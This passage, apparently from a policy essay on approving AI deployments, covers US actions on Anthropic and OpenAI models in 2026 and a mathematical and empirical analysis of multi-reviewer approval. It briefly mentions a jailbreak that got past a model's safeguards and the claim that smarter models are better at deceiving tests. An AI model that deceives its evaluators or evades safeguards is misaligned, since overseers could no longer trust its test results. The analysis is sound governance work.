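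Ofqual's head, Sally Collier, resigned eight days later. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, then removed Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant in the education department. Williamson stayed for another year and received a knighthood in 2022. Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the algorithm had done roughly what Williamson had asked for. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told a parliamentary committee that the regulator had first recommended holding exams with social distancing, and that the minister had decided to cancel them.

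Voters could react quickly because hundreds of thousands of families learned the result on the same morning and knew whom to blame. Harm from an AI model may be much harder to trace. The change the public wanted also raised the share of A-levels graded A or A* from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, and left some universities with more qualified students than places. It may still have been fairer than the algorithm, but four days of protest couldn't show whether it was.

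### Washington takes a role in releases

In 2026 the US government began to influence which AI models the public could use, without Congress passing a law about it. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced models on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump said he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China.

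Trump signed a weaker version of the draft AI executive order on 2 June. The draft had asked companies for 90 days' access to advanced models before release, and the final order asked for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities, which they would use to decide which models the order covered, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Participation was voluntary, and the law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order disclaimed any authority to create licensing requirements.

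Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic. The table shows who made the main decisions that month.

| Date | Decision | Who decided | Legal basis | Reasons given publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Companies may give the government early access | Trump | Executive order | The text of the order |
| 12 June | Foreign nationals need a licence to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Export control law | "National security", without details |
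| 26 June | Some "trusted partners" may use Mythos 5 | Lutnick | Exemption from the licence | Appropriate safeguards are in place |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group first | OpenAI, at the government's request | None needed for a request | Little beyond OpenAI's own explanation |
| 30 June | The controls on both Anthropic models end | Lutnick | Withdrawal of the licence requirement | Anthropic has made three commitments |

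### Two models withdrawn by letter

Lutnick's letter arrived three days after the public launch of Claude Fable 5. It barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the model. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply and no way to check users' nationality in that time. It therefore switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

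Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticizes the government's letter for giving no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that someone had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling models on these grounds would halt nearly every new launch in the industry.

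Spencer Fane reports that Amazon researchers discovered the jailbreak and used it to produce demonstration attack code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed official gave a different reason for the controls, blaming the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. If the official was right, the decision was partly about whether the government trusted Anthropic, which testing the model can't settle.

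The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs an export licence. According to Lawfare, such letters take effect immediately and skip the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Officials had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

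Lutnick cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies and a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter nevertheless covered people from every foreign country and didn't explain which military uses the models made possible. A user in another country who receives an answer also may not have received an export, since the model stays on Anthropic's computers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that three official opinions, still on the department's website, treated remote access to software as outside export law. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

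The government's best argument is that foreigners can copy much of a model without seeing its weights through "distillation", which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic itself has warned about this. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

A few weeks later, a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau. He said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessed the risks of such models. He wouldn't confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House before the letter, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

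Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models, so its motives are unclear. Whatever happened in this case, every competitor has a reason to lobby an official who can withdraw a single product.

The controls lasted 18 days. Before they ended, Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of attempts, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Spencer Fane reports that, in return for the models' release, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls but gave no criteria for doing so and no way to appeal. He said publicly that his department had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported when the model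 returned on 1 July.

The withdrawal improved a safeguard, and the government may have had classified evidence that would justify it. But voters who wanted to judge Lutnick's decision had little more than a leaked letter, an anonymous official's comment and the company's account. Lutnick is also an appointee, so voters can punish only the president or his party, and the Constitution bars Trump from a third term.

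### GPT-5.6, one customer at a time

OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, shows how much a government can control without issuing an order. In late June, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the model would go to a small group of partners first because the government had asked for this. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer", he wrote in a memo quoted in SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices.

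No statute required OpenAI to agree, but refusing would have been risky because the government had just taken a competitor's best product away from customers around the world. When a member asked Kessler in the House how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only.

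Neither the government nor OpenAI published the criteria for choosing customers. A customer left off the list had no formal decision to challenge, since OpenAI had technically chosen its own partners. A licensing law would at least have set a standard for approval and let applicants challenge a refusal in court.

### The White House accord

Three months later, Trump chose to leave more to the companies. On 29 September he and the leaders of six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

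- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives all these reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

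All four layers concern checking and reporting. They would help a board that wanted to refuse a launch, but none of them requires board approval for a launch or lets the government stop one. A president who endorses the accord can claim to have acted on AI safety without becoming responsible for any particular model, which would appeal to a politician if Healy and Malhotra are right about voters.

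### Amodei's proposal for a law

On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for legal powers that the accord lacks. He proposed five principles for a law: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and a way to pace the most advanced development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training runs or releases.

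Anthropic has voluntarily started a much shorter wait. Lotz reports that after the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei considers a general pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. He argued that fixed compliance costs are harder for small companies to bear. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $50 million spends 40%. Large developers could then support strict rules because the rules keep smaller ones out. Sacks was especially worried about the many small custom models that businesses build for themselves.

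A law could avoid most of this by covering only models above a certain level of capability, whoever makes them. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly those that anyone can download and modify. If those are dangerous too, Congress has to choose between burdening small developers and leaving their models uncovered, and it would face that choice even without Anthropic's proposal.

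Parts of Amodei's plan also don't fit the charge well. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they followed every rule. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, agrees with him on both points. A company that mainly wanted protection would more likely ask for one national rulebook and immunity for those who follow it. Anthropic could still gain from such a law, but a law can benefit both a large company and the public.

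The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) raises a harder objection. The conservative outlet points out that regulators could stop a company even from using a model internally, without showing that it poses an imminent danger. Amodei himself says that smarter models are better at deceiving tests and that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside them. The government almost certainly understands no more. Aviation and drug regulators, by contrast, can draw on decades of evidence from crashes and side effects.

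This is a strong argument against letting a minister judge test results. It is a weaker argument against regulation in general, because letting the developer decide alone doesn't improve anyone's understanding. If neither side can show whether a model is safe, someone still has to decide whether to release it in the meantime. That is a choice about who should bear the uncertainty, and elected politicians have a better claim to make it than engineers or executives do.

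By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, Congress had passed no new laws and there had been no real enforcement, according to VandeHei and Allen.

### Setting rules and deciding cases

Elected officials are better suited to setting the rules than to approving individual systems. Experts can judge whether a system is within a limit on acceptable risk, but legislators should set the limit because it depends on how much society values safety compared with new products. They can debate the limit publicly before they know whose product it will stop, which makes it harder to favour or punish a particular company.

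Legislators can influence who makes deployment decisions without making each decision themselves. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, both elected, negotiated the powers of OpenAI's safety committee and left decisions about individual releases to the committee's directors.

England's grading algorithm gives good reason to object to this division of labour. Williamson set the aim of keeping national results steady and Ofqual built the system, so when the results came out each could blame the other. The aim sounded harmless until students saw how it affected them. A minister who sets a rule should therefore have to publish what it would do to real cases before it takes effect. Ofqual could have shown in July how many pupils would lose a grade, and from which kinds of school.

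Some individual decisions will still reach politicians. Canada's rules already send the most dangerous government systems to a committee of ministers, and a threat to national security may not leave time for an agency's full review. English planning law offers one way to handle such decisions. A minister can take over a controversial building application from the local council, but an independent inspector usually holds a public inquiry first and writes a recommendation. The minister can reject the recommendation but must then publish it along with the reasons, which a court can review.

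An AI law could copy this and, drawing on Robodebt, also require the minister to obtain and publish independent legal advice. In a real emergency the minister could act first, but the order would expire within a few weeks unless the inspector's report and the minister's reasons were published by then. Lutnick could still have withdrawn Fable 5 on 12 June under such a law, but he would have had to explain publicly why it was dangerous.

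## Combining approvers

In the English planning arrangement, an inspector and a minister both consider the same application. AI companies also tend to involve several people in a launch. Anthropic requires two signatures, and OpenAI involves an advisory group, its leadership and a board committee. How much safety an extra approver adds depends on the rule for combining the approvers' answers and on whether each approver judges independently.

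### Both must agree, or either may approve

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of organising reviewers. In a hierarchy, a proposal needs approval from every level, while in a polyarchy it needs approval from only one reviewer. For AI deployments, a hierarchy would approve fewer dangerous systems but block more safe ones, and a polyarchy would do the opposite.

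Suppose developers submit 100 AI systems, 10 of them dangerous. A reviewer passes a share *s* = 95% of the safe ones and *r* = 30% of the dangerous ones. If two reviewers judge independently, the chance that both pass a system is the product of their separate chances.

| Rule | Dangerous systems approved, out of 10 | Safe systems blocked, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10*r* = 3 | 90(1 − *s*) = 4.5 |
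| Both of two must agree | 10*r*² = 0.9 | 90(1 − *s*²) ≈ 8.8 |
| Either of two may approve | 10[1 − (1 − *r*)²] = 5.1 | 90(1 − *s*)² ≈ 0.2 |

If both reviewers must approve, the first passes 3 of the 10 dangerous systems and the second passes 30% of those, so an average of 0.9 get through. But each reviewer also wrongly rejects some safe systems, so requiring both approvals nearly doubles the number of safe systems blocked. If either reviewer can approve, a dangerous system is blocked only when both reject it, which happens 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). An average of 5.1 dangerous systems then get through, though almost no safe ones are blocked.

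Requiring a second approval therefore stops 2.1 more dangerous systems but also blocks about 4.3 more safe ones. This is worthwhile if approving a dangerous system is more than about twice as bad as blocking a safe one. Otherwise, letting either reviewer approve is better. With the earlier ratio of 50 to 1, both reviewers should have to approve.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the comparison to a committee of *n* members that needs at least *k* approvals. If each member passes a system with probability *p*, the committee approves it with probability

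Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *p*^*j* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. For safe systems *p* is 95%, and for dangerous ones it is 30%. A committee of four that needs three approvals lets through 0.8 dangerous systems and blocks 1.3 safe ones. It does better on both errors than two reviewers who must agree, because a single mistaken objection no longer blocks a safe system. It also takes twice as much work. Sah and Stiglitz stress this cost, since an organisation that could add reviewers for free could get as close to perfect decisions as it liked.

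They also show that a committee should require more than a majority if its members are more likely to pass a bad proposal than to reject a good one, and if the bad proposals would together do more damage than the good ones would bring in benefits. Here the first condition holds, because a member has a 30% chance of passing a dangerous system and a 5% chance of rejecting a safe one. There are nine times as many safe systems as dangerous ones, so the second holds if one dangerous system does more than nine times as much damage as a safe one does good. An institution that adds members should also raise the number of approvals it requires, though by less than the number of new members, because approval otherwise becomes easier.

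### How a strict rule becomes a loose one

If a company lets managers ask another official to sign after one refuses, its signature requirement becomes, in effect, a rule that either may approve. If three officials judge independently and each has a 30% chance of approving a dangerous system, the chance that at least one signs is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Resubmitting the system to the same reviewer has the same effect if the reviewer looks at the file afresh each time. The company can prevent this by keeping a record of refusals, showing it to the next reviewer and requiring the team to explain what has changed.

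The same arithmetic applies across an industry. Sah and Stiglitz describe an economy of many firms as roughly a polyarchy made up of hierarchies. Suppose five AI companies each build a system with the same dangerous ability, and each requires two independent approvals. Each company has a 9% chance of approving its system, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 38%, and no company can fix this with its own rules.

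### When the second reviewer copies the first

The figure of 0.9 assumes that the second reviewer would have reached the same answer alone. Suppose instead that the second reviewer copies the first 80% of the time and makes a real judgement in the other 20%. The number of dangerous systems that pass is then

3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 2.58.

One reviewer alone would have let through 3, so the second signature adds little. If each new signatory copies the previous one 80% of the time, the company needs nine signatures to match two independent reviewers.

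Many hospitals have tried this by requiring a second nurse to check a child's medicine before the first nurse gives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Only 1% of those got an independent check, while 92.5% got a "primed" check, meaning that the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second.

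When nurses double-checked medication doses because the rules required it, the checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors, even though each double check took more than six minutes on average. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. This was an observational study, so careful nurses may have chosen more checks. But nurses who ask for a second opinion are probably also more likely to listen to it than nurses who need a signature.

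Other research on hospitals is similarly discouraging. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found only three good-quality studies, one of which linked double checks to fewer errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where the second check had become "performative at best". One nurse said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", and saw no reason to repeat the whole process.

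An approver reviewing the fifth small update to an AI system may reason the same way, even though small changes can add up, as they probably did with GPT-4o.

### Shared blind spots

Two reviewers can also make the same mistake without speaking to each other. If the tests missed a danger and both reviewers read only the test report, both will probably pass the system. In the worked example, suppose one reviewer passes three dangerous systems because their danger doesn't appear in the file. A second reviewer with the same file would pass all three as well.

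Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how often AI reviewers share errors. They asked 28 language models to approve or reject items in four tasks, such as judging whether a computer program was correct, and collected 174,384 votes. When they ran one model several times, its errors were almost perfectly correlated, and taking the majority vote of three runs barely improved the result. Openly available models from different families still had an average error correlation of about 0.6, where 1 means they share all their errors.

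Li and Hai also derive a limit on what a majority vote can achieve. If each reviewer is right with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the error rate of an infinitely large committee is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.8 and *ρ* = 0.6, this gives about 14%. A single reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, so an unlimited number of extra reviewers removes less than a third of the errors. The formula assumes that all reviewers are equally good and equally correlated, and the measurements come from benchmarks, so the real limit for deployment reviews could be higher or lower.

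An institution can improve its approval rule without knowing how correlated its approvers' errors are. In the same study, choosing the required number of approvals based on the severity of each error reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for correlated errors reduced it by only another 3 percentage points.

Companies that use AI to review their own launches should count several runs of one model as a single reviewer. AI reviewers have one advantage over people because, as *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out, designers can specify how a machine should err. A company could set an AI reviewer to flag too many systems and have people examine the ones it flags, as long as they also review the systems it passes.

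### Different evidence, and votes nobody can see

The best way to keep two approvers from missing the same problems is to give each one evidence that the other doesn't have. One could study the developer's tests while the other commissions new ones or examines how the system has behaved in monitored internal use. Both should still judge the same dangers, because if one covers biology and the other cybersecurity, each danger gets only one review.

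The form should also state what each signature means. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 English hospital trusts, describes one trust where the second signature was meant under the policy to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe. Similarly, a chief executive and a safety officer could each assume that the other had checked whether the filters worked.

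How approvers vote also matters. Until 2007, members of the FDA's advisory committees voted aloud, one after another. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) estimated that about half of the members were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that they actually did so in about 9% of these sequential votes.

The FDA then had members vote simultaneously. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compared 563 meetings before and after the change. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%, and the discussions before the vote covered a wider range of topics. Members asked each other more questions, and the quieter ones spoke more. The study attributes most of the fall in unanimity to these broader discussions, since members who could no longer see how others voted before casting their own votes had more reason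 to find out what the others knew.

The committees' recommendations also seem to have improved. Under the old system, 8.6% of the drugs that they recommended and the FDA approved later left the market for safety or other medical reasons, compared with 3.4% under the new one. Only 11 drugs left the market in total, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence on serious new warnings is stronger. Among drugs approved without the FDA's most prominent warning, the share that later received one fell from 33% to 9%, and the difference remained significant after the study adjusted for how long each drug had been on sale. The committees also recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so greater strictness doesn't explain the improvement.

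For an AI deployment, each approver could write down their findings and a provisional verdict before the meeting. They would then share the findings, keep the verdicts hidden, and vote simultaneously after the discussion. The FDA's experience supports simultaneous voting more directly than it supports written verdicts, but writing first makes it harder for approvers to attend without having read the file. It also leaves a record if someone changes their mind after hearing from the chief executive.

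Discussion makes a committee better than the formulas suggest. Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers share only a yes or a no. In practice, a reviewer who has found a danger can explain it to the others, who may then object too.

### Breaking a tie

If a deployment has two approvers, there must be a rule for what happens when they disagree. The rule can require both to approve, which lets either one stop the launch, or it can let the launch go ahead with approval from only one.

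A third option is to send disagreements to another reviewer. In the worked example, two independent reviewers would disagree about 12.75 of the 100 systems. If a third reviewer with the same error rates decided those cases, 2.2 dangerous systems would pass in total and 0.7 safe ones would be blocked. Compared with requiring both reviewers to approve, this approves about 8.1 more safe systems and 1.3 more dangerous ones. It is therefore better if approving a dangerous system is less than about 6.4 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

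At 50 to 1, a tie should stop the launch unless the third person is much better than the first two. A third person is worth having only if they pass fewer than 4% of the disputed dangerous systems, assuming they still pass 95% of the safe ones. A board that hears both sides and can order new tests might manage this, but an executive who only reads a summary probably wouldn't. The person who breaks ties also shouldn't be responsible for the product's revenue, or ties will gradually come to result in launches.

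### Silence and deadlines

Approvers sometimes don't answer. Suppose the second reviewer never opens half the files. If silence counts as approval, 1.95 dangerous systems pass instead of 0.9. If silence counts as refusal, only 0.45 pass, but about 49 of the 90 safe systems have to wait.

Approvers of dangerous systems should have to say yes explicitly. An overloaded reviewer will then delay launches, which looks terrible but is useful, because every waiting team will complain and the institution will have to find a reviewer with more time. When silence means yes, launches go ahead on schedule, nobody complains, and the overloaded reviewer appears to be doing the job. Silence also passed for agreement on the night before the Challenger launch.

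For low-risk systems, silence can reasonably count as approval after a fixed time. If a mistake would be minor and easy to reverse, holding up a useful tool until a busy official replies does more harm than good.

If a launch goes ahead by default when the review deadline passes, the reviewer must find any problem before then, and the team benefits from submitting a long file late. If the launch has to wait for approval instead, the team must provide convincing evidence in time, so it benefits from submitting a clear file early. The institution can still protect the team from indefinite delay by starting the clock when the file is complete, pausing it while the reviewer waits for missing evidence, and moving the case to a more senior person if the reviewer misses the deadline.

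Institutions can also save time by having everyone review at once. Sah and Stiglitz note that a hierarchy is the slowest arrangement, because each level waits for the one below, and that a delay can reduce a project's value if competitors act first. Reviewing in sequence does mean that later reviewers don't have to read files an earlier one has rejected. But in the worked example, the first reviewer rejects only 11.5 of the 100 systems, so sending all of them to both reviewers at once adds little work. Simultaneous review also keeps the second reviewer from seeing the first one's answer.

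### When more signatures dilute responsibility

People may put in less effort when they know someone else is checking the same thing, which psychologists call social loafing. If this makes two reviewers careless enough, they are no safer than one. In the worked example, this happens if having a colleague leads each reviewer to pass about 55% of dangerous systems instead of 30%, because the two together would then pass about 30% (0.55²), the same as one careful reviewer.

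Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, reviews earlier experiments on having two people check the same work. In one, people monitored an automated chemical plant alone or in pairs, and the pairs together cross-checked no more of its decisions than a person working alone. In another, the second person to check a document spent less time on it and missed more errors if the first checker had been highly reliable, but not if the first checker had been less reliable.

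Cymek's own experiments are more encouraging. Volunteers searched images designed to resemble breast X-rays for a hidden letter. When the second inspector in a pair couldn't see the first one's marks, neither put in less effort than people working alone. When second inspectors could see marks, which the experimenter had made accurate, they spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9. In the last part of the experiment the marks stopped appearing, but pairs still found 67% of the targets, while people working alone found about 36%.

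A second look can therefore help a lot, even if it is quicker than the first. But these were volunteers searching for a letter, with no career at stake and no senior colleague waiting for an answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that interruptions, heavy workloads and the belief that a check was unnecessary made hospital nurses less likely to follow double-checking rules. They also cite evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation, and warn that each checker may leave the responsibility to the other.

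People are most likely to loaf when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their colleagues seem competent and when everyone contributes the same thing. A launch form with eight senior signatures under one general statement meets all three conditions. If the system later causes harm, each signatory can say that seven other people approved it. Sah and Stiglitz observe that important decisions tend to need more people's approval, which makes each person's role less important.

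NASA avoids much of this by having one manager accept the risk while the technical authority agrees to specific points. An AI company could do the same, and add another signatory only if it can name something that this person will examine and nobody else will. People who only need to know about the launch can receive a copy.

### What the numbers leave out

Nobody knows the real error rates for AI deployment reviews. An institution rarely learns whether a system it blocked was safe, and a dangerous system it approved may do no visible harm for years. Economists can test models of combined approval more easily on investment decisions. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) cites a test that used data from mutual funds, whose gains and losses are on record.

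The best rule depends on these unknown numbers. If 10 in 100 systems were dangerous, a second required approval would be worthwhile only if approving a dangerous system were more than about twice as bad as blocking a safe one. If only 1 in 100 were dangerous, it would have to be more than about 22 times as bad. If it were 50 times as bad, a second approval would be worthwhile in both cases, but by a much smaller margin in the latter.

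A reviewer's error rate may also depend on what the previous reviewer did. After the first review in the worked example, only 3 of the 88.5 remaining systems are dangerous, or about 3.4%. Cymek notes that people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so in a hierarchy the last and most senior approver may have the hardest time spotting a dangerous system.

Developers also adapt to their reviewers. A team that expects a strict review may drop a dangerous project or fix it before submitting it, which makes the approvers' job easier. But if the team knows exactly which tests the approvers will read, it can also raise the system's scores on them without making the system safer. If this raised the share of dangerous systems that each reviewer passes from 30% to 60%, two independent reviewers who must both approve would let through 3.6 of the 10, more than the 3 that a single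 reviewer let through at the start. At least one approver should therefore use some tests that the team hasn't seen.

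## Telling a real review from a rubber stamp

An institution can choose its approvers well and combine them sensibly, and still end up with people who sign whatever reaches them. A careful approver and a careless one can both approve 99% of proposals, because teams stop submitting proposals they expect to be refused, and a good approver often gets a bad proposal changed before anyone records a decision. Outsiders usually look for rubber stamps by counting refusals, so they can mistake a careful approver for one.

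### Two counts of one court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether US agencies may wiretap or search people to gather foreign intelligence. It works in secret and usually hears only the government's side. Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* reports that agencies made 33,900 such one-sided requests from 1979 to 2012 and that the judges denied eleven.

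In 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks drew attention to the court, its presiding judge told the Senate that these figures cover only final applications (Walton, 2013). The government normally has to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff reads the draft, calls the Justice Department with questions and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The judge can then ask for more facts, hold a hearing or indicate that the request will be denied, and the government often changes or drops the request. Applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps go through a similar process, and judges rejected only five of 13,593 from 2008 to 2012.

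The court began counting the changes that summer and found that, from July to September, 24.4% of matters changed substantively because of something it asked or did. According to official figures cited by Lawfare, the court received 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance over the whole year, denied none and modified 34, or about 2%.

Walton was defending his own court, and he admitted that it takes judgement to decide whether a change was substantial and whether the court caused it. But Congress has since required the federal courts' administrators to publish a count that includes what happens to drafts. A report to Congress by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gives both counts for 2025:

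| Outcome in 2025 | Final applications for electronic surveillance | Electronic surveillance and searches, including drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 250 | 257 |
| Approved as proposed | 242 | 157 |
| Modified | 8 | 82 |
| Denied in part | Not listed separately | 15 |
| Denied, or dropped after a warning | 0 | 3 |

The court looks like a rubber stamp by the first count, but by the second it changed or refused 39% of the applications it received. The same calculation using the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' figures for 2024 gives about 26%. The office counts changes such as permission for a shorter period or a new duty to report back. It leaves out cases where the court's questions led the government only to add facts to its application, so the figures probably understate the court's influence.

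Even so, a court that asks many questions can approve a faulty file. FBI agents must keep documents that support the facts in each application. The Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) examined 29 approved applications. The department then told the court about 209 errors in them, four of which it considered material. Lawfare points out that most were technical and that none affected a ruling. But the judges had no practical way to find the errors, because they saw only what the government had written. Someone who approves an AI system from the company's file has the same problem, so an independent person should trace a sample of the file's claims back to the original data.

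### The gel that didn't exist

In the United States, researchers can't test an experimental drug or device on people until a panel called an institutional review board approves the trial. Some boards belong to universities, while others are private companies that researchers pay. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested three of the private boards (Kutz 2009, *Human Subjects Research*).

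His investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence and a gel named Adhesiabloc. The transcript of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012) describes their proposed study, in which an assistant would pour a litre of the gel into the patient's abdomen after an operation, while the surgeon was out of the room. The application didn't list what made up 97.5% of the gel.

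Two boards asked for things the investigators couldn't supply, such as the results of the animal tests the application mentioned. A member of one of these boards called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board, Coast IRB, approved the study unanimously and recorded that the gel was "probably very safe".

Coast did review the application to some extent. It made the investigators rewrite the consent form so that someone with a fifth-grade education could read it. One of its doctors asked whether the FDA had cleared the gel, as the application claimed, but said the answer wouldn't affect his recommendation. Nobody checked the FDA's public database. The chair relied on that recommendation and voted without reading the full plan. The researcher's licence was 19 years old and came from a state where doctors must renew every two years. When Congress began asking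 questions months later, Coast's staff discovered within a few hours that the company was fake.

At the hearing, Representative Edward Markey said Coast's records for five years showed that it had approved all 356 studies, with one dissent in 2,492 votes. Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, replied that the board had approved more studies than that, and that the figures might come from its audits, some of which had overturned approvals. He promised a full list.

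If Markey's figures are right, Coast approved 100% of its studies, and the surveillance court approved 99.97% of its requests up to 2012. Those rates are too close to distinguish the two reviewers, who differed in what they asked for. The court's staff wanted facts that could change the decision, while Coast's only demand was about the wording of a form.

The investigators had picked boards with light paperwork requirements, so the test doesn't show that a third of all boards would have failed. The two careful boards didn't question the forged licence either. The FDA later found that Coast had broken several rules, and the company was closing by the end of April 2009 (Koustas, 2009, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*).

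The investigators also set up their own review board, with a three-legged dog as its president. The health department listed it in an official directory, and a real company sent it a study to approve. An approver's official status is therefore poor evidence that it really reviews what it approves.

### How many approvals settle the matter

Suppose that 3% of submissions should be refused, and that a sound approver refuses exactly those. The chance that this approver refuses none of *n* submissions is 0.97^*n*, while a rubber stamp is certain to refuse none. An observer who initially considers the two equally likely, and then sees all *n* submissions approved, should put the chance of a rubber stamp at 1/(1 + 0.97^*n*).

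| Submissions, none refused | Chance of this with a sound approver | Chance that the approver is a rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 58% |
| 50 | 22% | 82% |
| 100 | 5% | 95% |
| 356 | 0.002% | Over 99.9% |

An observer learns almost nothing from ten approvals in a row. Coast's 356 approvals look damning, but the surveillance court fails this test too. If 3% of its 33,900 requests deserved refusal, it should have refused about 1,000, but it refused eleven. The formula gives the wrong result for the court because most of the bad requests had been changed or dropped before the final count. A long run of approvals is evidence against an approver only if the observer knows what happened to the drafts.

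AI companies release major models too rarely to produce long runs of approval decisions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days. At that pace, ten releases take three years, and the 99 needed to bring a sound approver's chance of never refusing below 5% take about 30 years. Even an approver who refuses one submission in four has a 6% chance of approving ten in a row. Observers have more to count in drug approval, where the FDA's advisory committees voted against 60 of 207 new drugs.

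A single refusal is also weak evidence of a real review. It shows that the approver doesn't approve everything, but the refused case may have been easy to decide. The two delays Zico Kolter described at OpenAI have this limitation.

### Better signs than refusals

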